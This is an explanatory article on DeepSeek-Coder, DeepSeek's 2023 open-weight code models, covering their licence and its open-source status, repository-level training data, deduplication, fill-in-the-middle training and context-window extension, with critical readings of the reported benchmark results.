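# DeepSeek-Coder: open-weight code models trained on whole repositories

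## What DeepSeek released, who made it and what the licence allows

DeepSeek-Coder is a family of language models for writing code, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in November 2023 for anyone to download. A language model learns from a large body of text to predict the next token, a unit of text that is often a few characters long. DeepSeek-Coder learned mainly from source code, so it can complete a function given the first lines. Liang Wenfeng, a co-founder of the hedge fund High-Flyer, had set up DeepSeek in Hangzhou earlier in 2023, and these were the company's first public models.

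*DeepSeek-Coder*, the technical report that followed (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), explains why DeepSeek made the models. The strongest code models of 2023 were closed. Their owners kept the weights, the learned numbers (parameters) that make up a trained model, and customers could only send text to the owner's servers and receive text back. Guo, Zhu and colleagues argue that this put such models out of reach for many researchers and developers. Taken literally, that is a little strong, since in most countries anyone could pay to use OpenAI's models. But customers could not study the weights, alter them freely or run the model on their own machines, which matters to a firm that does not want its source code to leave its own systems.

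An open-weight model removes those obstacles because anyone can download its weights, even if the developer doesn't publish the training data or training code. Open-weight code models already existed by late 2023, but the DeepSeek-Coder paper's sharper criticism is that they performed much worse than the closed ones.

The DeepSeek-Coder paper compares its models with both open-weight and closed models. StarCoder was an open-weight code model of about 15 billion parameters from BigCode, a research collaboration run by Hugging Face and ServiceNow. Code Llama was Meta's open-weight code model, built from its general model Llama 2 and released in 2023 in sizes from 7 to 34 billion parameters. GPT-3.5 Turbo was the closed OpenAI model behind the free version of ChatGPT, and GPT-4 was OpenAI's much stronger closed model, released in March 2023. The usual score in such comparisons is pass@1, the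 share of programming problems a model solves in one attempt, as judged by running tests. In the paper's results, the largest instruction-tuned DeepSeek-Coder model scores above GPT-3.5 Turbo on most tests but below GPT-4.

### Sizes, versions and dates

DeepSeek-Coder came in sizes of 1.3, 6.7 and 33 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, a common format at the time, the weights alone take up about 2.6, 13 and 66 gigabytes. An ordinary laptop can hold the smallest model in memory and a good consumer graphics card can hold the middle one, but the largest needs a data-centre card or several smaller cards.

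Each of the three sizes has a base version and an instruct version, making six models in all. A base model has been through only pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. It continues whatever text it receives, which suits autocompletion in a programmer's editor. An instruct model is a base model that its developers have trained further on examples of instructions and answers, so that it responds to requests such as "write a function that sorts these records by date".

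DeepSeek pretrained every model size from scratch on 2 trillion tokens covering 87 programming languages. It arranged much of the code by repository, the folder of files for one software project, and trained the models to fill gaps in text as well as continue it. It also extended the context window, the number of tokens a model can consider at once, to 16,384.

The licence for the weights is dated 23 October 2023. DeepSeek added it to the 6.7-billion-parameter base model's folder on the model-sharing site Hugging Face on 28 October, according to the folder's file history (DeepSeek, 2023), and made the weights public on 2 November. The technical report came out on 25 January 2024 and added a 7-billion-parameter model called v1.5, which DeepSeek made by training a general-purpose model further on code. When Guo and colleagues say in their introduction that "DeepSeek-Coder-Base 7B" performs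 about as well as a Code Llama model five times its size, they mean the original 6.7-billion model, rounded up, and not v1.5.

### The people behind it

The report has thirteen authors, most of them at DeepSeek. Daya Guo and Qihao Zhu are listed first, as "core contributors, ordered alphabetically by the name". The report does not identify Guo as the leader, although news stories and reference pages sometimes credit the work to a team "led by Guo". Zhu also lists an affiliation with Peking University, as does Yingfei Xiong. Liang Wenfeng is listed last.

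Guo had already worked on code models for several years. He was a co-author of CodeBERT (2020), a model that learned from functions paired with their written descriptions, and first author of GraphCodeBERT, which added information about how values pass between variables in a program. In April 2026, *ByteDance Hires Top AI Researcher From DeepSeek* (Wang, 2026) relayed a report that Guo had joined ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, to help develop its large models. The report came from the Chinese business outlet LatePost, which cited unnamed sources.

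### What the licence grants and what it asks in return

DeepSeek released the accompanying code under the MIT License, a short and common open-source licence that lets people do almost anything with a work as long as they keep the copyright notice. The weights are under the DeepSeek License Agreement, version 1.0, which DeepSeek (2023) wrote for them. According to its preamble, the agreement grants broad rights, as permissive open-source licences do, but forbids a list of uses. The design follows the OpenRAIL licences, which became widely known in 2022 through the image generator Stable Diffusion. StarCoder's licence belongs to the same family.

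The agreement gives users a perpetual, worldwide, royalty-free and irrevocable copyright licence to copy, build on, sublicense and distribute the model. Because the licence is irrevocable, DeepSeek cannot withdraw it from people who keep to the terms. The agreement also grants a patent licence on similar conditions, but anyone who sues over patents in the model loses that licence. DeepSeek claims no rights in the model's output, so it does not own programs that users write with the model's help. Users may also host the model as a paid online service.

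In return, users may not employ the model or its derivatives:

- in breach of any national or international law, or of other people's rights
- for military use of any kind
- to exploit or harm minors
- to produce or spread verifiably false information in order to harm others
- to produce or spread "inappropriate content subject to applicable regulatory requirements"
- to produce or spread personal data without authorisation or for unreasonable use
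- to defame, disparage or harass others
- for fully automated decisions that damage a person's legal rights or create or change a binding obligation
- to discriminate against or harm people on the basis of their social behaviour or personality
- to exploit the vulnerabilities of a specific group, such as its age or disability, in a way likely to cause harm
- to discriminate on the basis of legally protected characteristics

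Some of these restrictions cover conduct that is already illegal in most places, but others go further. The ban on military use has no exception for defensive or administrative work, and the item on "inappropriate content" depends on unspecified regulations.

Anyone who distributes the weights, or a modified version of them, must include the licence's restrictions in their own terms as an enforceable provision, provide a copy of the licence and mark the files they have changed. Companies that run the model as a service must bind their customers to the same restrictions. The licence otherwise lets them choose their own terms for their modifications and does not require them to publish what they have built.

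The licence defines a derivative unusually broadly. The definition includes modified copies of the weights and any other model trained on DeepSeek-Coder's outputs to make it perform similarly. Suppose a company has the 33-billion-parameter model write 100,000 programming exercises with solutions, then trains a small model on them to imitate the large one. The small model may contain none of DeepSeek's weights, but it is still a derivative, and all eleven restrictions apply to it and to everyone who receives it. An accounting program written with DeepSeek-Coder's help is treated separately, as output. The user is responsible for it, and no use of it may violate the licence.

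Chinese law governs the agreement, and the courts where DeepSeek's Hangzhou company is based have exclusive jurisdiction over disputes. DeepSeek also reserves the right to restrict use that violates the terms, "remotely or otherwise". It is hard to see how it could do so when the weights are stored on a user's own disk and run without any connection to the company.

### How unrestricted is "unrestricted commercial use"?

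In their abstract, Guo and colleagues describe the licence as permissive and say that it allows "unrestricted commercial use". But on the forum Hacker News, a developer of Continue, a tool that connects language models to code editors, doubted that the licence permitted commercial use at all. A DeepSeek employee replied in the thread.

The licence's text supports DeepSeek on commercial use. No clause forbids it, sets a fee, or caps the number of users or a business's revenue. The licence also permits hosting the model for third parties, which would make little sense if commercial use were forbidden. Meta's terms for Code Llama were stricter here. Companies with more than 700 million monthly users had to ask Meta for a separate licence, and nobody could use the outputs to improve language models outside the Llama family.

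The licence allows commercial use without fees but restricts what the model can be used for, so "unrestricted" is inaccurate. A defence contractor, for example, may not use the model for military work. The restrictions also cover the model's output, so the contractor may not use code written by the model for that work either. A bank that used DeepSeek-Coder to write software that cancels customers' contracts with no person involved would breach, or at least arguably breach, the clause on automated decisions. A start-up that distils the model into a smaller product must include DeepSeek's restrictions in its own customer contracts.

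DeepSeek also warns in the agreement that the model may contain personal information and works in which others hold rights, and it leaves the consequences to the user. The training data came from public repositories on the code-hosting site GitHub, and if the model reproduces part of a copyrighted program, the business that ships it carries the risk. DeepSeek provides the weights as is, with no warranty of non-infringement. Ordinary open-source licences disclaim warranties too, but a company lawyer would probably spend more time on this clause than on most of the forbidden uses.

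### Why it falls outside open source

Guo and colleagues call their models open-source throughout. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), an American non-profit, maintains the usual standard for that term, the Open Source Definition. Under the definition's sixth criterion, a licence may not bar anyone from using a program in a particular field of endeavour. A ban on military use breaks this rule, whatever the reason for the ban. The criterion exists because software usually combines hundreds of components, and if every author could add their own list of banned uses, no one could work out how they were allowed to use the combined product.

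ScanCode LicenseDB, a public database of software licences, classifies the DeepSeek licence as "source-available", meaning that people can obtain and inspect the work, but on terms that fall short of open source. The European Open Source AI Index's *DeepSeek-Coder* entry, which covers the 2024 successor DeepSeek-Coder-V2, lists the code's licence as open source and the model's DeepSeek licence as lacking approval from the Open Source Initiative.

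Even under a different licence, "open-weight" would describe DeepSeek-Coder more accurately than "open source", because DeepSeek did not release the training data. The 2023 agreement explicitly gives no licence to the data. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*, a policy brief on Chinese open-weight models, reports that many people consider an AI system truly open source only if its developers also share the training data and training code, and that few developers do so.

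The terms can still reasonably be called permissive. In software law, the word often marks a contrast with "copyleft" licences, which require people who distribute a modified program to release it under the same licence. Teplitskiy, Howard and Kouadio (2025), lawyers who advise companies, take a similar view in *Open Source Licensing Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Application*. They look first for a ban on commercial use, a ban on modified versions or a duty to share modifications on the same terms, and they find none of these in DeepSeek's custom licence. They mention the use restrictions but still judge the licence permissive. They mistakenly apply it to the weights of R1, which DeepSeek had put under MIT terms, but this doesn't affect their reading of the custom licence itself. The eleven restrictions would seldom affect a company that sells, say, bookkeeping software. Such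 a company would be most likely to overlook the duty to pass the restrictions on, which resembles a limited form of copyleft.

### The move to MIT terms

DeepSeek kept this arrangement for more than a year. A participant in the Open Source Initiative's forum thread *DeepSeek-R1* pointed out that the company's general models V2 and V3 had the same split, with MIT terms for the code and the DeepSeek agreement for the model. This changed on 20 January 2025 with R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. DeepSeek (2025) announced a "License Update" that put both R1's code and weights under the MIT License "for clear open access", and invited users to "distill & commercialize freely". For R1, this removed the list of forbidden uses, the duty to pass that list on, and the claim over models trained on the outputs. The announcement named only R1, so it did not change the terms of the 2023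 code models.

Later flagship models have kept R1's MIT licence. It covers V4's weights and code, according to the model card DeepSeek (2026) published in April 2026. DeepSeek gave V4.1-Flash, from September 2026, the same licence on Hugging Face.

An MIT licence gives a developer no contractual means of forbidding military use or any other use, so the developer can only control whether to publish the weights. DeepSeek set conditions for that decision in December 2026. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), the company now compares each new model with the strongest existing open-weight and frontier models in several areas of risk: cyberattacks, chemical and biological dangers, harmful manipulation and loss of control. DeepSeek can release a model that stays below the best open-weight model. One that matches or exceeds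 it needs further analysis, safeguards and approval. At the highest of the three tiers, DeepSeek will not publish weights without documented evidence that the model is sufficiently below the company's own red lines. The company tests candidates for open release without the protections of its online service, because people who download the weights can run them that way.

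## Building the training data from whole repositories

DeepSeek-Coder's training data is unreleased, and almost everything outsiders know about it comes from the technical report. The main change from earlier practice was to stop treating each source file as a self-contained text. Programmers split a project into many files, and code in one file often calls functions defined in another. To complete a line that begins `total = add_vat(`, for example, a model needs to know which arguments `add_vat` takes and in what order, but the function may be defined in a file in another folder.

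Most earlier code models learned from single files. When BigCode trained StarCoder, it sometimes put the repository's name, the file's name and the repository's number of stars (how many users bookmarked it) before the code, according to *StarCoder* (2023). This gave the model some information about where each file came from, but the other files in the same stretch of training text were random, according to BigCode's later report, *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024). Guo and colleagues argue that models trained on single files struggle with whole projects, so they joined files from the same project and tried to put each definition before the code that uses it.

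### Filtering and ordering the files

DeepSeek collected public GitHub repositories created before February 2023 and kept files in 87 programming languages. It then filtered the files with rules much like StarCoder's. One rule removed files with an average line length over 100 characters or any line over 1,000, because such long lines are typical of machine-generated code. Another removed files where letters made up less than a quarter of the characters. JSON and YAML files, which mostly hold data and settings, were kept only if they had between 50 and 5,000 characters. The filtering left 32.8% of the original volume.

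DeepSeek then worked out which files depended on which by searching the code with regular expressions (patterns for matching text) for statements such as `import` in Python, `using` in C# and `include` in C. Files linked directly or indirectly formed a group, and each group became one training sample. A comment at the top of each file gave its path. A file with no links formed its own group, much as in the older datasets.

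A topological sort is the usual way to put definitions first within a group. It counts each file's unmet dependencies, places a file that has none, lowers the count of every file that depends on it, and repeats. This fails when two files import each other, because neither count ever reaches zero. DeepSeek's version takes the file with the fewest unmet dependencies, even if that number isn't zero.

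Suppose a project has four files. `config.py` imports nothing, `models.py` imports `config` and `utils`, `utils.py` imports `models`, and `app.py` imports `models` and `utils`. The table shows the unmet dependencies at each step.

| Step | config | models | utils | app | File placed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | `config.py` |
| 2 | placed | 1 | 1 | 2 | `models.py`, after a tie |
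| 3 | placed | placed | 0 | 1 | `utils.py` |
| 4 | placed | placed | placed | 0 | `app.py` |

An ordinary sort would stop after `config.py`. DeepSeek's continues with either `models.py` or `utils.py`, depending on how it breaks the tie, so the order is either config, models, utils, app or config, utils, models, app. Either way, one of those two files comes before something it needs, which no ordering can avoid.

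The method can also make an avoidable mistake by placing a file before one it imports, even when the importing file is not part of a cycle. If a fifth file, `cli.py`, imports only `app`, it has one unmet dependency once `config.py` has been placed, the same number as `models.py` and `utils.py`. The published algorithm has no rule for ties, so it may place `cli.py` before `app.py`. The developers of Google's CodeGemma instead deleted the less important links until no cycle remained and then ran a normal sort, which keeps the remaining dependencies in order, according to *CodeGemma* (2024).

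Matching import statements as text also misses real dependencies. Java classes in the same package can use each other without any import, and Java is the largest language in the corpus. In C#, `using` names a namespace, which may cover dozens of the project's files or none. A Python program can load a module whose name it computes at runtime. Matching can also produce false dependencies, such as from an import that someone has commented out. Guo and colleagues don't report how often the links were wrong.

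### Removing duplicates, poor code and test problems

GitHub contains a lot of copied code, and training on many near-identical texts wastes compute and encourages memorisation. The usual remedy is to compare files and keep one from each near-identical set. Guo and colleagues object that this can break a project. If `utils.py` also exists elsewhere, the filter may delete it here and leave `app.py` importing a missing file. They instead joined each repository's code into one text, compared those texts, and removed repositories that nearly duplicated others. The reasoning is sound, though earlier rules on line length and the share of letters had already removed individual files from the same projects.

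Repository-level deduplication leaves in code that is copied across otherwise different projects. If a thousand projects each include the same library, it stays in the data a thousand times. *OpenCoder* (2024), the report on a later code model, compared repository-level and file-level deduplication on 486 million Python files from GitHub. The repository-level method kept 99.5 billion tokens and the file-level method kept 32.7 billion. About 68 billion tokens in the larger set were still near-duplicates that could be removed. The OpenCoder team then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on each set, and the one with file-level deduplication did clearly better on HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short Python problems. Those problems ask for single functions, so the experiment doesn't test the cross-file ability that DeepSeek wanted to protect. But it suggests that DeepSeek's corpus held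 a lot of repetition. The final version of that corpus has 75 million Python files, more than twice the 30 million that OpenCoder's file-level method kept.

*Seed-Coder* (2025), from ByteDance's Seed group, describes two versions of the same code, one deduplicated by file for training on short inputs and the other deduplicated by repository for training on long ones.

DeepSeek next used a compiler, a quality model and hand-written rules to remove code with syntax errors, poor readability or low modularity (code not divided into sensible parts). Guo and colleagues don't describe the quality model or say how much code it removed. ByteDance's *Seed-Coder* describes a similar filter in more detail. The company had a general DeepSeek model grade about 222,000 files from 0 to 10 on readability, modularity, clarity and reusability, trained a small model to imitate the grades, and dropped roughly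 the lowest-scoring tenth of the files.

The last filter was meant to keep test problems out of the training data. DeepSeek removed any piece of code that shared a 10-gram, a run of ten consecutive units of text, with HumanEval, MBPP or the mathematics tests GSM8K and MATH. For test strings of three to nine units, it looked for an exact match. This filter catches copied problems and solutions, but it can miss a solution with renamed variables or a problem that someone has reworded or translated. Later sections discuss signs that some contamination remained.

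### The finished corpus and how often the models read it

After these steps DeepSeek had 798 gigabytes of code in 603 million files. Java made up 18.6% of it, Python 15.1% and C++ 11.4%, and the seven largest languages together made up about three quarters. The amount of code varies widely among the other eighty, but more than thirty of them have between 0.8 and 0.95 gigabytes each. This looks like a deliberate cap, though Guo and colleagues mention none. Rust, by then a popular language, has 0.61 gigabytes, much less than Fortran.

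Code was 87% of the training mix. Another 10% was English text about code, from documentation files on GitHub and the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange, and 3% was Chinese articles unrelated to code.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how many times the models were trained on the same code. Code made up 1.74 trillion of the 2 trillion training tokens. At 3 to 4 bytes a token, 798 gigabytes of code is 200 to 266 billion tokens, so the models were trained on it about 6 to 9 times. The number is probably toward the lower end of that range, because DeepSeek's tokenizer has a vocabulary of only 32,000, which tends to make tokens short. Guo and colleagues describe the 798 gigabytes as disk size, and if that means compressed files, there was more text and fewer passes.

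Guo and colleagues give no figure to check this estimate against. Comparable projects repeated their data less, 4.5 to 5.3 times for the StarCoder 2 models and 3.5 to 4 times for OpenCoder. The estimate may be too high for the smallest DeepSeek model, which has 1.3 billion parameters. An independent blogger notes in *DeepSeek Core Readings 0* that this model's training curves end at 1 trillion tokens, although the report's text gives 2 trillion for every size. Training on 1 trillion tokens would halve its number of passes.

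### Did repository-level pretraining help?

Guo and colleagues call their work "the first attempt" to build repository-level data into pretraining, which is wrong as a general claim. Researchers had already joined all the files of each GitHub repository into one long document for *Memorizing Transformers* (2022), a study of models with an added memory. They shuffled the files but kept those in the same folder together. For a second dataset, of computer-checked proofs, they ordered the files by their imports, so that later files used results proved in earlier ones. DeepSeek can more plausibly claim to have been early in using the idea for a large, general-purpose code model that anyone could download.

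*DeepSeek-Coder* also reports that repository-level data "can significantly boost the capability of cross-file code generation", based on an ablation on CrossCodeEval, a benchmark in Python, Java, TypeScript and C#. According to *CrossCodeEval* (2023), the benchmark's makers used static analysis, which examines code without running it, to find places where the right completion depends on another file. They took the code from repositories created between March and June 2023, after the cut-off for DeepSeek-Coder's training data.

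DeepSeek compared its 6.7-billion-parameter base model with a version trained only on single files. Both received snippets that a keyword search had retrieved from other files in the project. The exact-match scores are the percentage of completions identical to the original code.

| Language | Repository-level, no retrieval | Single-file, with retrieval | Repository-level, with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
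| Python | 9.53 | 16.02 | 16.14 |
| Java | 10.80 | 16.64 | 17.72 |
| TypeScript | 9.59 | 13.23 | 14.03 |
| C# | 5.26 | 14.48 | 16.23 |

Repository-level pretraining added 0.1 points in Python and 0.8 to 1.75 in the other languages. Retrieval added 4 to 11 points to the same model. On a looser measure that gives credit for near misses, the single-file version was slightly ahead in Python and about a point behind elsewhere. The C# gain is an eighth of the single-file score, so the effect isn't negligible, but Guo and colleagues give no error margins, and "significantly" is too strong for these numbers.

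The test was also poorly suited to measuring the benefit of training on whole repositories. DeepSeek capped the whole input at 2,048 tokens and the material from other files at 512, perhaps fifty lines of code. A model that had learned to connect a call with a definition ten files earlier had almost no chance to use that skill. When BigCode ran the same benchmark for StarCoder 2, it allowed 12,800 tokens from other files, 25 times as many. DeepSeek's ablation therefore shows a small benefit on short inputs but does not measure the effect on long ones. DeepSeek also did not report results for the single-file version without retrieval.

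### What later work found

Later developers also used repository-level data but ordered the files differently. BigCode considered several arrangements for StarCoder 2 and chose random order within each repository. *Every Sample Matters* (2025), the report on the Ling-Coder model, describes 132 billion tokens of repository-level data and a dependency sort that also handles cyclic dependencies. For Seed-Coder, ByteDance sorted Python, Java and C files by dependency but left HTML, SQL and shell scripts in random order. DeepSeek's method of regular expressions followed by a topological sort was still in use at the end of 2025, in the training data for the open model *K2-V2* (2025).

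Several teams also moved repository-level data to a late stage of training. According to the *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report* (2024), Alibaba first trained Qwen2.5-Coder on 5.2 trillion tokens of single files, then on about 300 billion tokens of repository-level data with inputs four times as long. The stated aim was to help the model handle long inputs better. Seed-Coder was trained in the same order.

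None of these reports separates the effect of order from the effect of longer inputs. Sapronov and Glukhov (2025), in *On Pretraining for Project-Level Code Completion*, came closest. Working at the software company JetBrains, they took the 1.5-billion-parameter OpenCoder, extended its context window from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens by changing how it encodes position, and trained copies on about a billion tokens of Python projects in different arrangements. Each copy then had to predict the next line of a file, given up to 16,384 tokens of the project. On lines that use something defined elsewhere in the project, exact match came out as follows:

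- 0.0 for the original model, which could not handle inputs of that length
- 9.8 with the position setting changed but no further training
- 45.2 after training on single files of up to 4,096 tokens
- 48.4 after training on projects with their Python files in random order
- 48.8 with the files nearest in the folder tree placed last, next to the code to complete

Nearly all the improvement came from adapting the model to the new position setting, and training on single files was enough for that. Including other project files in the training text added about three points, and arranging them sensibly added less than half a point. DeepSeek's own 1.3-billion-parameter model scored 42.3 on the same test, below the copy trained only on single files, although the two models differ in many other ways.

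Sapronov and Glukhov tested only one small model, in one language, with a brief period of extra training. They didn't try a dependency sort, and file order could still matter more when used throughout pretraining. But no published comparison shows a clear benefit from file order itself. The evidence better supports the explanation that models gain mainly from adapting to long inputs and, to a lesser degree, from related files appearing in those inputs.

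*Unseen-Codebases-Domain Data Synthesis and Training Based on Code Graphs* (2026) points out that a topological order does not always place dependent files next to each other, which may explain why sorting achieves so little. In a large project, `config.py` may come first and a file that uses it two hundredth, and the two end up in different pieces when the sequence is cut to fit the context window. The paper proposes following paths through the dependency graph instead, so that each dependent pair appears side by side at least once.

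Ordinary repositories may also contain few long-range connections to learn from. In *OctoLong*, Paul, Helm and colleagues (2026) measured the share of tokens that become much easier to predict when a model sees all the preceding text instead of only a recent stretch, and found that it was 1.8% in ordinary repository code. They raised it to about 7% by starting from one Python file and following each call to its definition, even into the outside libraries that a project installs. They traced the calls with a language server, the software that code editors use to jump to a function's definition. It finds links that text patterns miss.

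Paul and colleagues then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on a mix that was 12% this material. It scored 3 to 3.5 points higher on three long-input code tests than a version trained on an older mix. The two mixes also differed in their shares of books, academic papers and other text, so the gain can't be attributed to the code alone, let alone to the order of the files.

Other developers have also trained models on a project's history. ByteDance trained Seed-Coder on 74 million commits (recorded changes to a repository) to predict which files a change would touch and how. The *IQuest-Coder-V1 Technical Report* (2026) describes training examples that follow a repository as it develops. DeepSeek's 2023 pipeline ordered each project's files by their imports but did not use the code's history.

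## Filling gaps, reading longer inputs and restarting from a general model

Programmers often change code that already exists, so a completion tool has to insert text into the middle of a file. A model trained only to predict the next token is poor at this because it works from left to right. Suppose a programmer has written the first and last lines of this function and wants the tool to supply the second:

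```python
def add_vat(price, rate):
    tax = price * rate
    return price + tax
```

Given only the first line, a model might well write `return price * (1 + rate)`. The arithmetic is right, but the function now returns before the existing last line, which uses the undefined variable `tax`. An ordinary model estimates P(middle | prefix), the probability of the missing text given the text before it. Filling the gap requires P(middle | prefix, suffix), the probability given the text on both sides.

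Fill-in-the-middle (FIM) training gets there by rearranging the training text and leaves the model's design alone. DeepSeek followed a recipe from OpenAI, which Bavarian, Jun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Language Models to Fill in the Middle*, tested at length. The developer cuts a file at two random points and moves the middle piece to the end. The model still predicts from left to right, but both the prefix and the suffix now come before the piece it has to predict. In prefix-suffix-middle order, the example becomes:

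```
BEGIN def add_vat(price, rate):
    HOLE
    return price + tax END tax = price * rate
```

BEGIN, HOLE and END stand for three special tokens. The model card reproduced on Hugging Face calls them "fim begin", "fim hole" and "fim end", while the technical report calls the first one "start". An end-of-text token follows the middle. When a programmer uses the tool, the editor sends everything up to END, and the model writes until it produces the end-of-text token, which signals that it has connected the two sides. In a demonstration from DeepSeek, a quicksort function lacks the line that opens its loop, and the 6.7-billion-parameter base model supplies `for i in range(1, len(arr)):`.

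### How much of the text to rearrange

Bavarian and colleagues trained models of eight sizes, from 50 million to 6.9 billion parameters, once with half of the documents rearranged and once with none. Both versions were equally good at ordinary left-to-right prediction on code and natural language, a result the researchers called "FIM-for-free". The model still trains on all three pieces of a rearranged file, so it also learns ordinary prediction from them. Teaching a model to fill gaps later, by fine-tuning, took much more compute, which is a good reason to do it during pretraining.

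DeepSeek ran its own ablation with the 1.3-billion-parameter design on the Python part of its data. Three runs rearranged 0%, 50% and 100% of the files for fill-in-the-middle (FIM) training. A fourth used a 50% rate of masked span prediction, which hides several stretches of a text and trains the model to restore them. In the infilling test, models had to restore one line removed from a HumanEval solution. The model trained at 100% FIM was the best at this and the worst at ordinary completion. At 50%, FIM did better than masked span prediction. Guo and colleagues chose 50% FIM as a compromise. They show the results only as curves.

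This result doesn't necessarily contradict "FIM-for-free", because at 100% the model never trains on a file in its normal order, and DeepSeek tried nothing between 50% and 100%. Gong, Cheung and colleagues (2025) provide more telling evidence in *Structure-Aware Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining for Code*. They note that the OpenAI team found no harm at rates of up to 90%, but in their own experiments a rate of 70% with random cuts lowered scores on ordinary code generation. DeepSeek's 50% was therefore a safe choice, but its ablation was too coarse to show that it was the best one.

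DeepSeek also rearranged each file before packing the files into fixed-length training sequences. If a sequence ends partway through a rearranged file, the middle can lose its prefix or suffix. Guo and colleagues credit this order of operations to Bavarian and colleagues at OpenAI, who described it but got better infilling by cutting the text into sequences before rearranging it, and used that method in their main runs.

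### The infilling scores

DeepSeek compared its finished models with others on a test from BigCode, which made the small code model SantaCoder. The test removes one line from a program and counts how often a model restores it exactly. The last column is the plain average of the scores for the three languages.

| Model | Python | Java | JavaScript | Mean as printed | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
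| SantaCoder 1.1B | 44.0 | 62.0 | 74.0 | 69.0 | 60.0 |
| StarCoder 16B | 62.0 | 73.0 | 74.0 | 69.7 | 69.7 |
| Code Llama 7B | 67.6 | 74.3 | 80.2 | 69.7 | 74.0 |
| Code Llama 13B | 68.3 | 77.6 | 80.7 | 75.5 | 75.5 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 57.4 | 82.2 | 71.7 | 70.4 | 70.4 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 66.6 | 88.1 | 79.7 | 80.7 | 78.1 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 65.4 | 86.6 | 82.5 | 81.2 | 78.2 |

DeepSeek clearly led in Java, but in Python both Code Llama models beat DeepSeek's largest model, which had at least two and a half times as many parameters. The blogger 152334H points out in *DeepSeek Core Readings 0* that the technical report never discusses this.

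Four of the seven printed means differ from the plain averages. Unequal numbers of problems per language can't fully explain this, because the other three means match the plain averages to the decimal. SantaCoder's 69.0 may be a typo for 60.0, and Code Llama 7B's mean may have been copied by mistake from StarCoder, one row up, which has the same mean.

The errors affect Guo and colleagues' claim that their 1.3-billion-parameter model, "despite being the smallest", outperforms StarCoder and Code Llama. SantaCoder is smaller, and on plain averages DeepSeek's small model leads StarCoder by less than a point, entirely because of Java, and trails both Code Llama models. It trails Code Llama 13B even on the printed means. On plain averages, the 33-billion model also loses nearly all its advantage over the 6.7-billion one, which strengthens the case for DeepSeek's advice to use the 6.7-billion model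 in code editors.

DeepSeek repeated the test in June 2024 for its next code model, this time scoring only the first line that each model wrote (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2024, *DeepSeek-Coder-V2*). In Python, the score of DeepSeek's 33-billion-parameter model rose from 65.4 to 80.5, while Code Llama 13B's fell from 68.3 to 60.7. The 1.3-billion-parameter model now beat both Code Llama models in every language and matched or beat StarCoder, so the earlier claim holds on these figures.

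A footnote describes the new results as "slightly different" and attributes the difference to the first-line rule. The rule could explain DeepSeek's gain, since a model no longer loses credit for writing the right line and then continuing. But it can't explain Code Llama's loss, because an answer that matches in full should also match in its first line. Something else must have changed, perhaps the layout of the prompts. The scores changed so much between two tests by the same company that the Python ranking is not very reliable.

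### Fill-in-the-middle since then

DeepSeek kept using FIM in later models, but less. Of the two Coder-V2 models, only the smaller, with 16 billion parameters, was trained with FIM, at a rate of 50%. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives a rate of 10% for V3, the general model of December 2024. It also reports that FIM did not harm next-token prediction in Coder-V2, which presumably refers to the smaller model.

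For *Seed-Coder*, ByteDance used a fill-in-the-middle rate of 50% in regular pretraining and 10% in the next stage. It also put the suffix before the prefix, which worked slightly better, possibly because models make the best use of the start and end of their input. This order puts the code just after the gap at the start and the code just before the gap at the end.

Other researchers have changed where the code is cut. A random cut can split a variable name in two, which is not how people edit programs. Gong and colleagues parse each file into a syntax tree and hide complete units, such as an expression, a loop or a function. They trained models of 1 and 8 billion parameters with a FIM rate of 70%. These models scored up to 5 points higher on standard infilling tests than models trained with random cuts, without losing ability at ordinary generation. *Structure-Aware Corpus Construction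 and User-Perception-Aligned Metrics for Large-Language-Model Code Completion* (2025) proposes a similar method that checks that the code around the gap is still valid syntax.

### From 4K to 16K tokens

A model also needs a long context window to use a whole project. DeepSeek did most of the pretraining with a window of 4,096 tokens, then extended it by changing how the models encode position.

The models use rotary position embedding (RoPE). When a model compares two tokens, it represents each of them by a list of numbers, 128 at a time in DeepSeek-Coder. RoPE groups these into 64 pairs, treats each pair as a point on a flat surface, and turns the point around the centre by an angle that depends on the token's position in the text. The position part of the comparison then depends only on the difference between the two angles, and so on how far apart the tokens are. For pair *i* (from 0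 to 63) of a token at position *m*, the angle in radians was:

- before the change: *m* × 10,000^(−2*i*/128)
- after the change: (*m*/4) × 100,000^(−2*i*/128)

The first pair turns fastest, by one radian per token before the change and a quarter of a radian per token after it. The slowest pair took about 54,000 tokens to complete a full turn before the change and takes about 2.1 million after it.

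Beyond position 4,096, the slow pairs reach angles that did not occur in training, and a model's predictions tend to become much worse. Dividing positions by 4 gives token 16,384 the angles that token 4,096 had before, but it makes neighbouring tokens harder to distinguish. Raising the base from 10,000 to 100,000 slows the slow pairs further and barely changes the fast ones.

Guo and colleagues write that these settings could in theory handle 64K tokens (65,536). They don't show the calculation, but the formulas make it plausible. The pairs at risk are those that never completed a turn within 4,096 tokens. After the change, they turn at least 20 times more slowly, so their angles stay within the range covered in training even at 65,536 tokens, which is only 16 times as far. In practice, however, the team found that output was most reliable within 16K tokens. Keeping the angles in that range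 doesn't train the model to connect tokens that are 60,000 positions apart.

DeepSeek's documents give different figures for how much training the extension took. The technical report lists 1,000 extra steps, each with 512 sequences of 16K tokens, or about 8.4 billion tokens in total. The project's README describes 1.8 trillion tokens at 4K followed by 200 billion at 16K, and the 16K portion is about 24 times the report's figure. Neither explains the difference. The smaller figure is technically plausible, since Sapronov and Glukhov later made the same extension to a small model using about a billion tokens.

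On either account, at least 90% of the pretraining used a 4K window. Before the last stage, joining a repository's files in order could therefore help only where a definition and its use fell within 4,096 tokens of each other. This seriously limited what DeepSeek-Coder could have learned from whole projects.

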